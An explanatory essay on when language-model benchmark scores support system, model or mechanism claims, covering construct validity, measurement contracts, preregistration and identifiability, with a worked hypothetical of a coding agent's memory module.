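# Whether a language-model benchmark measures a claimed mechanism or system improvement

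## What a benchmark score is and what it can be evidence for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The published result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks a model got right. Teams that build on these models use these scores to decide whether a change was worth making. They rewrite the instructions, retrain the model or add a tool, then run the benchmark again. Whether a higher score shows that the change worked depends on what they ran and compared, and on what they mean by "worked".

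### From task to score

The mathematics benchmark GSM8K is a simple example. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems for diagnosing how models fail at multi-step reasoning. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one of them: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The model writes out a solution, and its answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored answer, 72. The set is split into 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing, so each correct test answer adds 0.1 percentage points to the score.

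A benchmark uses two pieces of software to produce a score, a harness and a grader. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, runs the model on the task. It supplies the prompt and any tools and memory, and it sets the number of retries and the limits on time or text. The grader scores the finished attempt. For GSM8K, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare two numbers. For an essay or a customer-service conversation, it is often a model judge, which is another language model given a list of criteria.

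The harness is much larger for an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, using tools, looking at the results and choosing its next step. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, the agent receives a problem report from a real Python project and edits the code. The grader then runs the project's tests, and the attempt passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome, which is the state of its environment when it finishes. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together, as the guide also points out, so the score is for the whole system.

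### Phenomenon, task, metric and claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark in four parts. The phenomenon is the ability or property of interest, the task is what the model has to do, the metric is the scoring rule, and the claim is what the researchers conclude about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. The claim depends on who is making it, and might be that a model can do grade-school word problems or that it can reason.

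At each step from phenomenon to metric, other factors begin to affect the score. A GSM8K problem requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues saw the arithmetic as a possible distortion and gave their model a calculator, as Bean and colleagues note, whereas *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* left the arithmetic to the models. A model that reasons well but multiplies badly could get different scores in the two set-ups, and both would be called GSM8K scores. Contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data, can also affect the score. Models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

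They consider GSM8K a generally valid benchmark for performance on grade-school mathematics questions, and have doubts only when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

### Three claims from one result

In a hypothetical example, a team adds a memory module to its coding agent. The module saves notes while the agent works and later gives the relevant ones back to the model. On a benchmark of 200 coding tasks, the agent solves 104 (52%) without the module and 116 (58%) with it. Both runs use the same underlying model.

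The most modest reading is a system claim, that one whole system does better than another under stated conditions. The score measures this almost directly, because both agents faced the same 200 tasks and one solved twelve more. Luck could account for some or all of that difference, and error bars help estimate that risk. The team can make this claim without a theory of memory, and a customer choosing between the two agents for work much like the benchmark may not need to know more.

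A model claim is that one model does better than another in any reasonable harness. The invented result cannot support such a claim, because it involved only one model. If the company announced that its model had become a better programmer, it would be crediting the model with a change to the software around it. Comparing two models can still lead to this error. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model seemed to have improved at a task involving database queries. The newer model tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The newer model had scored higher in the broken harness, so a system claim limited to that harness would have held, but the model claim largely did not.

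The hypothetical team most likely wants to claim that the agent solves more tasks *because it remembers*. That is a mechanism claim, which credits a result to a named component of a system or a named process inside a model. But the memory module also makes the prompt longer and may lead the agent to spend more steps on each task. Either effect could produce the same 58% score even if the agent remembered nothing useful. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* makes a similar point about falling scores. When an agent's pass rate drops, the rate alone is usually not enough to tell whether the model was overconfident, skipped its checks or invented a command option. If the longer prompt caused the team's improvement, there are simpler ways to lengthen a prompt, and a year spent refining the memory module would be wasted.

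### Validity and reliability

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone tested a language model. A construct is an abstract property that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or mathematical reasoning, so nobody can check a test score against it. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that it needed four types of validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called the term "construct validity" the committee's chief innovation. Construct validity is how far a score is evidence about the property it is named after.

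Several narrower kinds of validity contribute evidence to that judgement, and *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives AI examples of each. Content validity is how well a benchmark covers the ability it is meant to measure. A "reasoning" benchmark made up of arithmetic word problems lacks it because it leaves out causal, spatial and many other kinds of reasoning. Criterion validity is agreement with a trusted outside standard. That standard can be available now, such as expert programmers' judgement of code that was scored automatically, or it can be a later outcome, such as how useful an assistant turns out to be at work. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same ability. If GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant validity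 is weaker agreement between measures of different abilities, so GSM8K scores should follow MATH scores more closely than they follow scores on commonsense knowledge.

Later theorists treated validity as a property of how people interpret and use test scores, rather than of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already written, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). The psychologist Samuel Messick later combined the various kinds of validity into one judgement about what scores mean and how people use them, and he counted a test's social consequences as part of the evidence. Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure, the argument-based view, in which the user of a test sets out every step from the score to the conclusion and finds support for each. Kane warns that "a chain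 of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link" (quoted in Reynolds, 2026, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*).

Denny Borsboom disagrees. He holds that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores, however people later use the results. Salaudeen and colleagues reject this definition for AI because it leaves out the decisions that people base on scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, see less of a conflict, since Borsboom's account concerns what validity is and Kane's concerns how we could know that a test has it. That seems right, and a mechanism claim needs both accounts, because the claim is about a cause and the team still has to argue for it step by step.

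Freiesleben and Zezulka carry Kane's view over to benchmarks in a short formula:

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measured scores *M* support an inference *I* only when combined with assumptions *A*. The weakest inference is that the model would do about as well on more problems of the same kind. This is justified if the test items played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from one population of problems, and are numerous. Stronger inferences need more assumptions. The researcher states them, gathers evidence for and against each, and then limits the inference to what the evidence supports.

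Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, as their worked case. When other researchers rebuilt it with new images, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise caution about absolute error rates but accept the claim about which models are better. This gives some support to reported gains, since a gain is a comparison between models. However, they also cite work in which the gaps between models shrank once experts allowed each image several correct labels, so a ranking can hold even when much of the difference disappears.

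Reliability is a separate matter. It is how far a score or ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the test under other admissible conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose rankings barely move from one run to the next. Its authors took the tasks from a popular tutorial site, and the models at the top are exactly those that had the site in their training data. The scores are reproducible, and what they measure is memory of particular solutions. The chapter writes the score of model *i* on item *j* as

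$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

Here θ is the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, *N* is an unwanted influence that many items share, such as memorised text or a tendency to choose answer A, and *z* is whatever is peculiar to that model on that item. The weights λ and γ set how strongly each item depends on the ability and on the unwanted influence. Adding items makes the score steadier because the *z* terms tend to average out, but the *N* term remains because it pushes many items in the same direction. A longer test can therefore make the score more precise without making it a better measure of the ability. If the invented team ran its two agents a hundred times and got 52% and 58% on every run, it could be confident of the difference but would know no more about memory.

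### Wider claims need stronger evidence

The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more support it needs. This idea is central to Salaudeen and colleagues' framework. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could infer that it will also answer textbook linear algebra questions, or that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The evidence is the same for both, but the second inference goes much further beyond it, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, about which olympiad problems provide little evidence.

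To place a claim, Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether it concerns something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or a construct. Then they ask whether the thing claimed is the thing measured. They apply this to GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

| Claim based on GPQA accuracy | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|
| The system answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | That the questions cover the fields, and that the result holds in other settings where the claim should apply |
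| The system answers scientific questions in general | The same, and that GPQA scores predict results on an outside standard such as real graduate exams |
| The system can reason in general | All of that, and that the score reflects reasoning more than specialist knowledge or memorised text |

They judge that the original GPQA paper provides weaker evidence for broader claims. For instance, nobody had compared GPQA scores with other explicit tests of reasoning. A score that fails to establish reasoning can still support a narrower claim, so they do not conclude that the benchmark is worthless. One weakness of the framework is that it has no unit for the distance between a measurement and a claim, and they describe their own ratings of the evidence as subjective. Two careful readers could agree that the third claim needs more evidence than the first and still disagree about whether a particular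 paper has supplied enough.

A mechanism claim is also hard to place on this scale. "The memory module caused the gain on these 200 tasks" covers the same tasks and agents as the system claim, but it is about what caused the gain. Running the two agents on five more benchmarks would widen the system claim but add little support for the mechanism claim, because the agents' prompts would still differ in length on every benchmark. Reynolds, who studies how evidence passes from one claim to the next, likewise holds that a causal claim has to meet causal requirements and that general evidence of robustness is not enough.

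### How often benchmark papers make the case

Bean and colleagues checked how much of this reasoning published papers include. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers coded each paper's phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

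Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was claimed to measure. Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which has no agreed definition in the field. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

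These figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what random answering would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on the questions that matter most here: 0.305 on whether a paper assessed its benchmark's validity, 0.317 on whether the definition was contested, and 0.073, barely better than chance, on whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all. The paper's appendix also counts 225 contested phenomena and 203 with agreed definitions, which would put the contested share nearer 53% than 47.8%. The data support nothing more precise than "about half" for either definitions or evidence of validity. The 16.0% comes from a simpler question, whether a paper reports such statistics, but the appendix lists no agreement score for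 it.

The review also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, as distinct from papers reporting that a new module works. A benchmark introduced without evidence of validity may still be good, and later users can supply that evidence themselves, but they cannot assume that someone already has.

Official guidance has started to ask evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside testers on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, requests this partly because the definition limits what evaluators may claim afterwards. It does not cover how to interpret the results. A team that wants to claim an improvement has to settle that too, and to write a measurement contract before testing. The contract states what the team will change, what it will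 hold fixed and which conclusions each outcome would allow.

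## Writing the claim and its conditions down: the measurement contract

Several papers from 2026 use "measurement contract", or a close variant, for rather different documents, so the term is not yet standard. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) proposes the broadest version, a "claim contract" for closed-loop systems, where the system's own actions determine which data the evaluators see. Before the run, the evaluators decide what evidence must exist before they compute a score, what counts as one independent observation, how to measure the system's exposure to whatever they changed, what normal data look like, and which conclusions are independent of each other.

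*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a narrower contract for value profiling, the attempt to work out which values a language model's answers favour. A model can rate a single response, choose between two responses or write an answer freely, and earlier studies often averaged the results. The contract attaches a separate claim to each kind of answer. A claim that spans them needs enough usable data in each of four sets of questions.

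*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, uses "evaluation contract" to mean a list of technical requirements, such as accepting thirteen images in one request. Stenstrom and colleagues had sent the same 128 tasks to the same model through two hosting companies and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25. A later check showed that the first service rejected requests with more than four images. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), although it advertised eight times as many. A leaderboard that listed only the model's name could not show either limit. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore define the system under test by eight parts, including the hosting route, the numerical precision and the harness.

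Other papers use "contract" for the mechanics of a run. *SURE-EVAL* (2026) separates an execution contract, which covers the model, software and hardware, from a scoring contract, which covers the data and the evaluator. In *GroundEval* (2026), a contract is the set of scoring rules for a task, which software drafts from an observed run and a person corrects. A team that claims an improvement needs something from each of these. It needs to fix both the claim and the software, because it can repeat a run exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion, and the claim alone doesn't show what was run.

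### From a loose idea to a measurement

A team has to decide what the words in a claim mean before writing it down. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-stage process from political science. It begins with a background concept, the full range of meanings people give a word. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition linking the word to things they can observe. They then build measurement instruments from the definition, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and apply them to data to get measurements. The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers choose the groups, define the concept through particular patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and write guidelines for annotators, who count the patterns.

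AI researchers usually go straight from a loose idea to a measurement instrument without explicitly defining the idea. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts.

It is easy to take the same shortcut with "memory." The hypothetical team with the memory module could mean that its agent recalls earlier tasks, that it keeps track of its plan, or that it can still use facts that have dropped out of its prompt. If the team chooses the last meaning and limits it to a single attempt, the instrument is a comparison between runs in which the module returns such facts and runs in which it does not. The measurement is the difference in tasks solved. A colleague who cannot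 read the evaluation code can still object to the definition, which is one of the reasons Wallach and colleagues give for separating the definition from the instrument.

### The clauses

A contract starts with the claim and the estimand, the exact quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, give a template: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The population is easy to get wrong. If a company wants to know how often its search assistant stereotypes people in ordinary use, but takes its examples from testers who were trying to elicit stereotypes, the estimate will be far too high.

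Stenstrom and colleagues also distinguish a system's average on their 128 tasks from whether it would still lead another system on a new set of tasks built the same way. The average has no sampling error because it covers all 128 tasks, but a claim about new tasks needs an interval. They rank one system above another only when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The team then writes two lists, one of what it changes and one of what it holds fixed. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows why, using one of its own results. Language models played buyers and sellers of hotel rooms in a test of two marketplace rules meant to protect buyers. The rules seemed to raise welfare, the combined gain of buyer and seller, by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for models of three sizes. But the agents under the rules had also received a different form for making offers and a more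 flexible procedure for choosing among them. When both groups used the same form and procedure, the effects were +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8 units.

The team has to name its grader exactly, including the version. In *ASSERT*, which presents a method for audits that start from a written specification, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had three model judges score the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 for deception. The pass rate was 80% with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, 82% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Grok 4.3. Each judge also produced a different ranking of three systems. Changing the answer key can have a similar effect. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) scored stored predictions from two systems that extract relations between named things from documents, using an old key and a corrected one. On one measure the systems swapped places, though the new leader's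 margin was too small to tell from a tie.

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. In the hotel study, the four buyer profiles with the largest gains averaged +229 when each had a single conversation per condition. With three fresh conversations each, the average fell to +37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. The repeats showed how much conversations vary, but there were still only four buyers, so Zhu and Chang averaged each buyer's repeats before comparing anything. Counting every repeat as a new buyer would have narrowed the interval without adding any information about buyers.

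The contract also states what evidence is needed before a score can be interpreted. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the values in models' ratings with those in their free answers. The estimate was positive in all 18 configurations where they could compute one, and 14 of the intervals excluded zero. Without a rule fixed in advance, these results would have passed for a solid finding. Their rule required at least 80% usable coverage in each of the four question sets. No configuration reached it, so they report that none supports the claim.

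The last part of the measurement contract states which conclusions each outcome allows and forbids. The hotel study has two verdicts for a test that cannot answer its question. The test is Invalid when a known design fault blocks the interpretation, and Inconclusive when the question makes sense but the data are too few or too noisy. Zhu and Chang judge their first result Invalid and the corrected rerun Inconclusive, so neither result shows that the marketplace rules are useless.

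### Refuse, decompose, refresh

Zhu and Chang tested their claim contract on a simulated policy (a set of rules for choosing actions) rather than a language model. The policy had 24 components and ran at three levels of demand, giving 72 combinations. The evaluators planted faults in the components and checked whether summary data about the policy's behaviour revealed them. Even a large fault could go unseen in a component that the policy rarely used, because there would be little data on it.

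To *refuse* means to return no score when there is too little data. The clean runs came in 15 batches, and a combination qualified only if at least 14 batches contained enough observations of it. Of the 72 combinations, 55 qualified. Zhu and Chang report the other 17 as abstentions, and one more dropped out when they compared the clean runs with new ones, which left 54. If they had counted the 18 missing combinations as "no fault found", or left them out without saying so, readers would have thought the results covered every combination.

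To *decompose* is to give separate verdicts on separate questions: whether the test ran as planned, whether false signals were rare enough, and whether each hypothesis held. There is no overall pass or fail. On false signals the count was 0 of 20 healthy components, which does not make the rate zero. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no false signal in 20 independent components would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

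$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

The result is therefore compatible with a false signal in about one component in seven. The policy evaluation only just met the limit of 0.20 that Zhu and Chang had set beforehand, since a single false signal would have raised the bound to about 0.216.

To *refresh* is to respond to an alarm about changed data by recomputing the reference, rather than treating the alarm as proof of a fault. A separate detector, which compares current data with a stored reference, raised alarms on 29 of 45 fault-free batches, a false-alarm rate of 64% if every alarm is taken to mean a fault. The reference came from the middle level of demand, and the detector raised no alarms on the 15 batches from that level. All 29 alarms came from batches with higher or lower demand, where the data had changed.

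The study is better evidence for refusing and decomposing than for refreshing. The recomputation used the same stored data, so it could not have produced a different result, and Zhu and Chang call it a smoke test. They also warn against applying their thresholds to other systems, but the arithmetic still applies. If a team picks 20 of its agent's passing solutions at random, checks them by hand and finds no false passes, it gets the same upper bound of 0.139.

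### A contract for the memory module

The hypothetical team probably used its original 200 tasks throughout development, so a proper test needs new ones. The team's contract could read as follows.

| Clause | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this model and harness, the agent solves more tasks because the module returns information that it found earlier in the same attempt |
| Estimands | Differences in mean pass rate: (1) real notes minus no module; (2) real notes minus neutral notes |
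| Population of tasks | Bug fixes in Python projects like those in the benchmark; a script picks 400 at random that the team has never run |
| What changes | Module off; module on; module on but returning neutral notes, equally long and at the same points, with no information about the task |
| Held fixed | Model version, prompts, other tools, and limits on steps, tokens and time |
| Grader | The projects' own tests, at a fixed version. Crashes and time-outs count as failures; the team repeats an attempt only after an outage at the model's provider |
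| Unit of analysis | The task, with five attempts per version averaged before any comparison |
| Evidence required first | For every task, the reference solution passes and the unrepaired code fails. For estimand 2, the module returns notes on at least half of the tasks, and a reader finds no task information in 50 sampled neutral notes |
| Expiry | A new model version, harness or grader requires a new run |

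The team then writes down what it will be entitled to conclude. "Above zero" means that the whole 95% interval lies above zero.

| Outcome | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Both differences above zero | The module raises the pass rate on such tasks, and the information in the notes contributes | The model is a better programmer; the module will help in other work |
| Only real notes minus no module above zero | The system with the module does better | It does better because it remembers; the content of the notes is useless |
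| Only real notes minus neutral notes above zero | Real notes beat neutral ones | The module improves the agent |
| Neither above zero | The test found no improvement | The module has no effect |
| Too few notes, or neutral notes that leak information | The system result alone | Anything about memory |

The team would need a separate rule for concluding that the notes' content hardly matters. It might decide that a gain under three points is too small to matter, and draw that conclusion only if the upper end of the second interval is below three points.

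The neutral notes are a sham, a placebo version of the change. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used one in a similar experiment. They froze agents in the middle of a task after a mistake, added a note with the correct value, and let another model continue. It got 66% of the next few items right, against 51% with a neutral note of the same length in the same place. In another version they rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value already, although the wrong one was still stored. Before collecting any data they fixed their main estimand:

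$$D = (T - N) - (F - O)$$

*T* is the success rate with the truthful note, *N* with the neutral note, *F* with the falsified history and *O* with the original one. Each edit has its own control, so the effect of adding any message at all is not counted in *D* as an effect of the truthful note. Falsifying the history lowered success from 50% to 44%, and *D* was 22 points.

Even a neutral note can affect an agent, as Pakhomov and colleagues found for one model on a second benchmark. If neutral notes distracted the coding agent, it could do better with real notes than with neutral ones even if the real notes didn't help. The contract therefore also requires the agent to do better with real notes than without the module.

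### Preregistration and the objections

If a team keeps its contract private, it can change the terms after seeing the results. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers file their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan on a public, time-stamped register before they collect data. The practice is long established in clinical trials, and van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made an early case for it in natural language processing. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much the choices that preregistration restricts can affect a result. She ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen earlier. Depending on the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers, the models showed strong human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse. Her template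 therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried during development, which the memory team should disclose too.

Some registrations also state what happens if the study departs from the plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) set a rule that any recorded deviation would reduce every claim to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the paper reported that study without a verdict.

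The most practical objection is the number of runs required. The memory contract calls for 6,000 attempts (three versions, 400 tasks, five attempts each), while the original comparison took 400. A team can partly address this by matching the contract to its claim. If it is making only the system claim, it can leave out the neutral notes and save a third of the runs. The paperwork takes little effort by comparison. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, provide a template for recording each run and estimate that once a harness fills it in automatically, each further record takes almost no effort.

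Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit suggests that researchers seldom publish such records. They scored papers from 0 to 1 on five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four that introduced older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none identified its software environment exactly. One auditor scored everything in a single pass, so the figures are rough. By their scores, leaving out the harness field, which applies only to agents, would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that including it lowers the average.

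Omissions like these matter when somebody tries to repeat the work. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) cites a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the published results.

Another worry is that contracts will discourage exploration. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, point out that many good projects start from curiosity about a model and produce findings nobody could have listed in advance. If registered studies gain prestige, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label it as exploration. This seems sufficient to me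 for a product team, which can tinker for months and write a contract only for the final comparison.

A harder problem, raised by Søgaard and colleagues, is that most benchmarks are public, and researchers have usually seen results on them before they register anything. Their "prediction" may then only restate what they already know. The remedy is new data, which *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) obtained by waiting for new models. It tested 14 existing models, registered its protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied the protocol to six models that came out later. Waiting for new models suits a claim about models in general, but the memory team's claim is about one agent, so it needs new tasks, and its contract specifies 400.

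Contracts can also give a false impression of precision. Somebody chose the three points, the 80% coverage and the limit of 0.20. Fogliato and colleagues' audit shows how misleading a single fixed specification can be. When the same judge rescored the same conversations, the pass rate stayed between 81% and 83%, but changing the judge could move it by 15 points.

A team can reduce this risk by naming several reasonable graders in advance and requiring its conclusion to hold under all of them. Lu and colleagues tried something similar, declaring a tie whenever different scoring contracts disagreed about which system was better. This rule caught all 14 reversals in a set of translation systems, but only 3 of 13 in their relation-extraction data. Most of the ties it declared between translation systems were false, as were most of the ties declared under any single metric. The objection therefore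 still partly holds. A threshold chosen before the results are known is still arbitrary, but nobody could have chosen it to make those results look good.

The most serious objection is that a team can write a flawless contract for the wrong test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi concede that a paper could earn full marks for disclosure with an unsuitable benchmark, a poor baseline or a contaminated training set. The first hotel experiment could have had a complete contract that described both offer forms, and Zhu and Chang could have followed it exactly. Readers would have been more likely to notice the two forms, but someone would still have had to see why they mattered.

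Removing that difference did not settle whether the experiment tested the intended claim. In a small check by Zhu and Chang, sellers told to press harder for profit earned less than sellers with the ordinary instructions, 33.8 units against 57.5. The check used only three buyer profiles and two conversations for each, too few to conclude that the sellers were not pursuing profit. But a study of rules that restrain profit-seeking sellers needs evidence that its sellers seek profit, and a list of fixed settings cannot provide that evidence.

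## Whether the test can tell the claimed mechanism from its rivals

A team can follow its contract exactly and still collect observations that fit more than one explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Checking the total again would not show which of these was bought, but counting the fruit would, because the first purchase has nine pieces and the second has eight.

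Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough observations of the kind they are collecting could determine it. In the hypothetical memory team's original comparison, the effect of memory is not identifiable, because a longer prompt alone could produce the same pass rates no matter how many tasks the team ran.

### When observations settle a claim

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turn this idea into a check that researchers can do before they run any model. They start by listing the ways in which a model might behave. Each is a policy, here meaning a fixed rule that gives a response to every input, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the whole list. The observation support *O* is the set of responses that the test records. The estimand τ gives each policy a value, 1 if it has the claimed property and 0 if it does not. Two policies are observationally equivalent on *O*,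 written $h \equiv_O h'$, if they give identical responses throughout *O*. The test identifies the property exactly when

$$\tau(h) \neq \tau(h') \;\Rightarrow\; h \not\equiv_O h' \quad \text{for all } h, h' \in \mathcal{H}$$

In words, any two policies that differ in the property must also differ somewhere in the recorded responses.

To prove this, suppose two policies differ in τ but give the same responses on *O*. Luo and colleagues call such a pair a collision. Any method of working out τ from those responses returns the same value for both policies, so it is wrong about at least one of them. If there are no collisions, all policies that give the same responses share one value of τ, and researchers can determine that value from the responses. The argument does not depend on sample size, so repeating the test cannot remove a collision.

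*Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) applies this criterion to benchmark data and credits the idea to a 1950 paper by Koopmans and Reiersøl. It also points out that the equivalent explanations may differ in other respects as long as they all give the same value for the quantity in question. The memory team could therefore learn that the content of the notes matters without learning how the agent uses it.

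### A case worked by hand

A small logic problem has three lines: Mara has a key; Tom has a bicycle; anyone with a key can open the store. The model must label the statement "Mara can open the store" TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN. The correct answer is TRUE.

A researcher makes two edited versions. One replaces "Mara has a key" with "Mara has a coat". The text no longer establishes whether Mara can open the store, so the correct answer changes from TRUE to UNKNOWN. The other is a sham edit, which changes the text but leaves the correct answer as TRUE. It adds the line "Ines has a lamp". Three models might respond as follows.

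| Behaviour | Original | Answer-changing edit | Sham edit | Responds correctly to edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | TRUE | UNKNOWN | TRUE | Yes |
| Never updates | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | No |
| Reacts to any edit | TRUE | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | No |

All three models answer the original problem correctly, so a benchmark of a thousand such problems would give each a perfect score. The model that never updates its answer fails the answer-changing edit but passes the sham edit, and the model that reacts to any edit does the reverse, so only a test with both edits identifies the property. The original problem doesn't help separate these three models, though it would if the list included a model that got it wrong.

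### Seven policies and 36 cells

Luo and colleagues' own problems are also short sets of facts and rules, and a separate program works out the correct answers before any model is tested. Besides using the three versions of each problem, they vary which of the letters A, B and C stands for TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN, which gives six possible assignments. They also use two readouts, or ways of obtaining the answer. Either the model writes a letter, or the researchers take whichever of the three letters it gives the highest probability. That makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 combinations, or cells, for each problem.

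To have the property, a policy must solve the original, follow the answer-changing edit and keep its answer after the sham edit, in both readouts and under all six letter assignments. One of the seven policies on the list, the ideal one, does all of this. The other six are its rivals. One never updates, one reacts to any edit, one always gives the same letter, one updates only under some letter assignments, and two go wrong in just one readout. Comparing the policies on paper gives these results:

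| What the test records | Cells | Groups of policies it can tell apart | Rivals that match the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Plus the answer-changing edit | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Plus the sham edit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Plus the other readout | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plus all six letter assignments | 36 | 7 | 0 |

The order of the four additions is arbitrary, so Luo and colleagues also checked all 16 combinations. Leaving out any one addition lets at least one rival pass as the ideal policy.

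All the same, a test does not need 36 cells. For each rival *h*, the researchers list the cells in which its response differs from that of the ideal policy *h*\*:

$$D_h = \{\, o \in O_{\text{full}} : h(o) \neq h^*(o) \,\}$$

A smaller set of cells is sufficient if it is a hitting set, meaning that it includes at least one cell from each of the six lists. The case worked by hand has two lists, one containing only the answer-changing edit and the other only the sham edit, so the smallest hitting set contains both. In the full audit, no single cell separates more than four of the six rivals from the ideal policy, so at least two cells are needed. Of the 630 possible pairs, 26 (about 4%) are sufficient. In each of these, one cell has an answer-changing problem and a written answer, and the other has a sham problem and an answer taken from the probabilities.

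This is consistent with the finding that all four additions are necessary, because every sufficient pair uses something from each. Every such pair includes both edits, both readouts, and a letter assignment that exposes the policy that updates only under some assignments. With 36 cells, a computer can quickly check every pair. For much larger tests, an exact search can become impractical, and a common shortcut is to keep adding whichever cell exposes the most remaining rivals.

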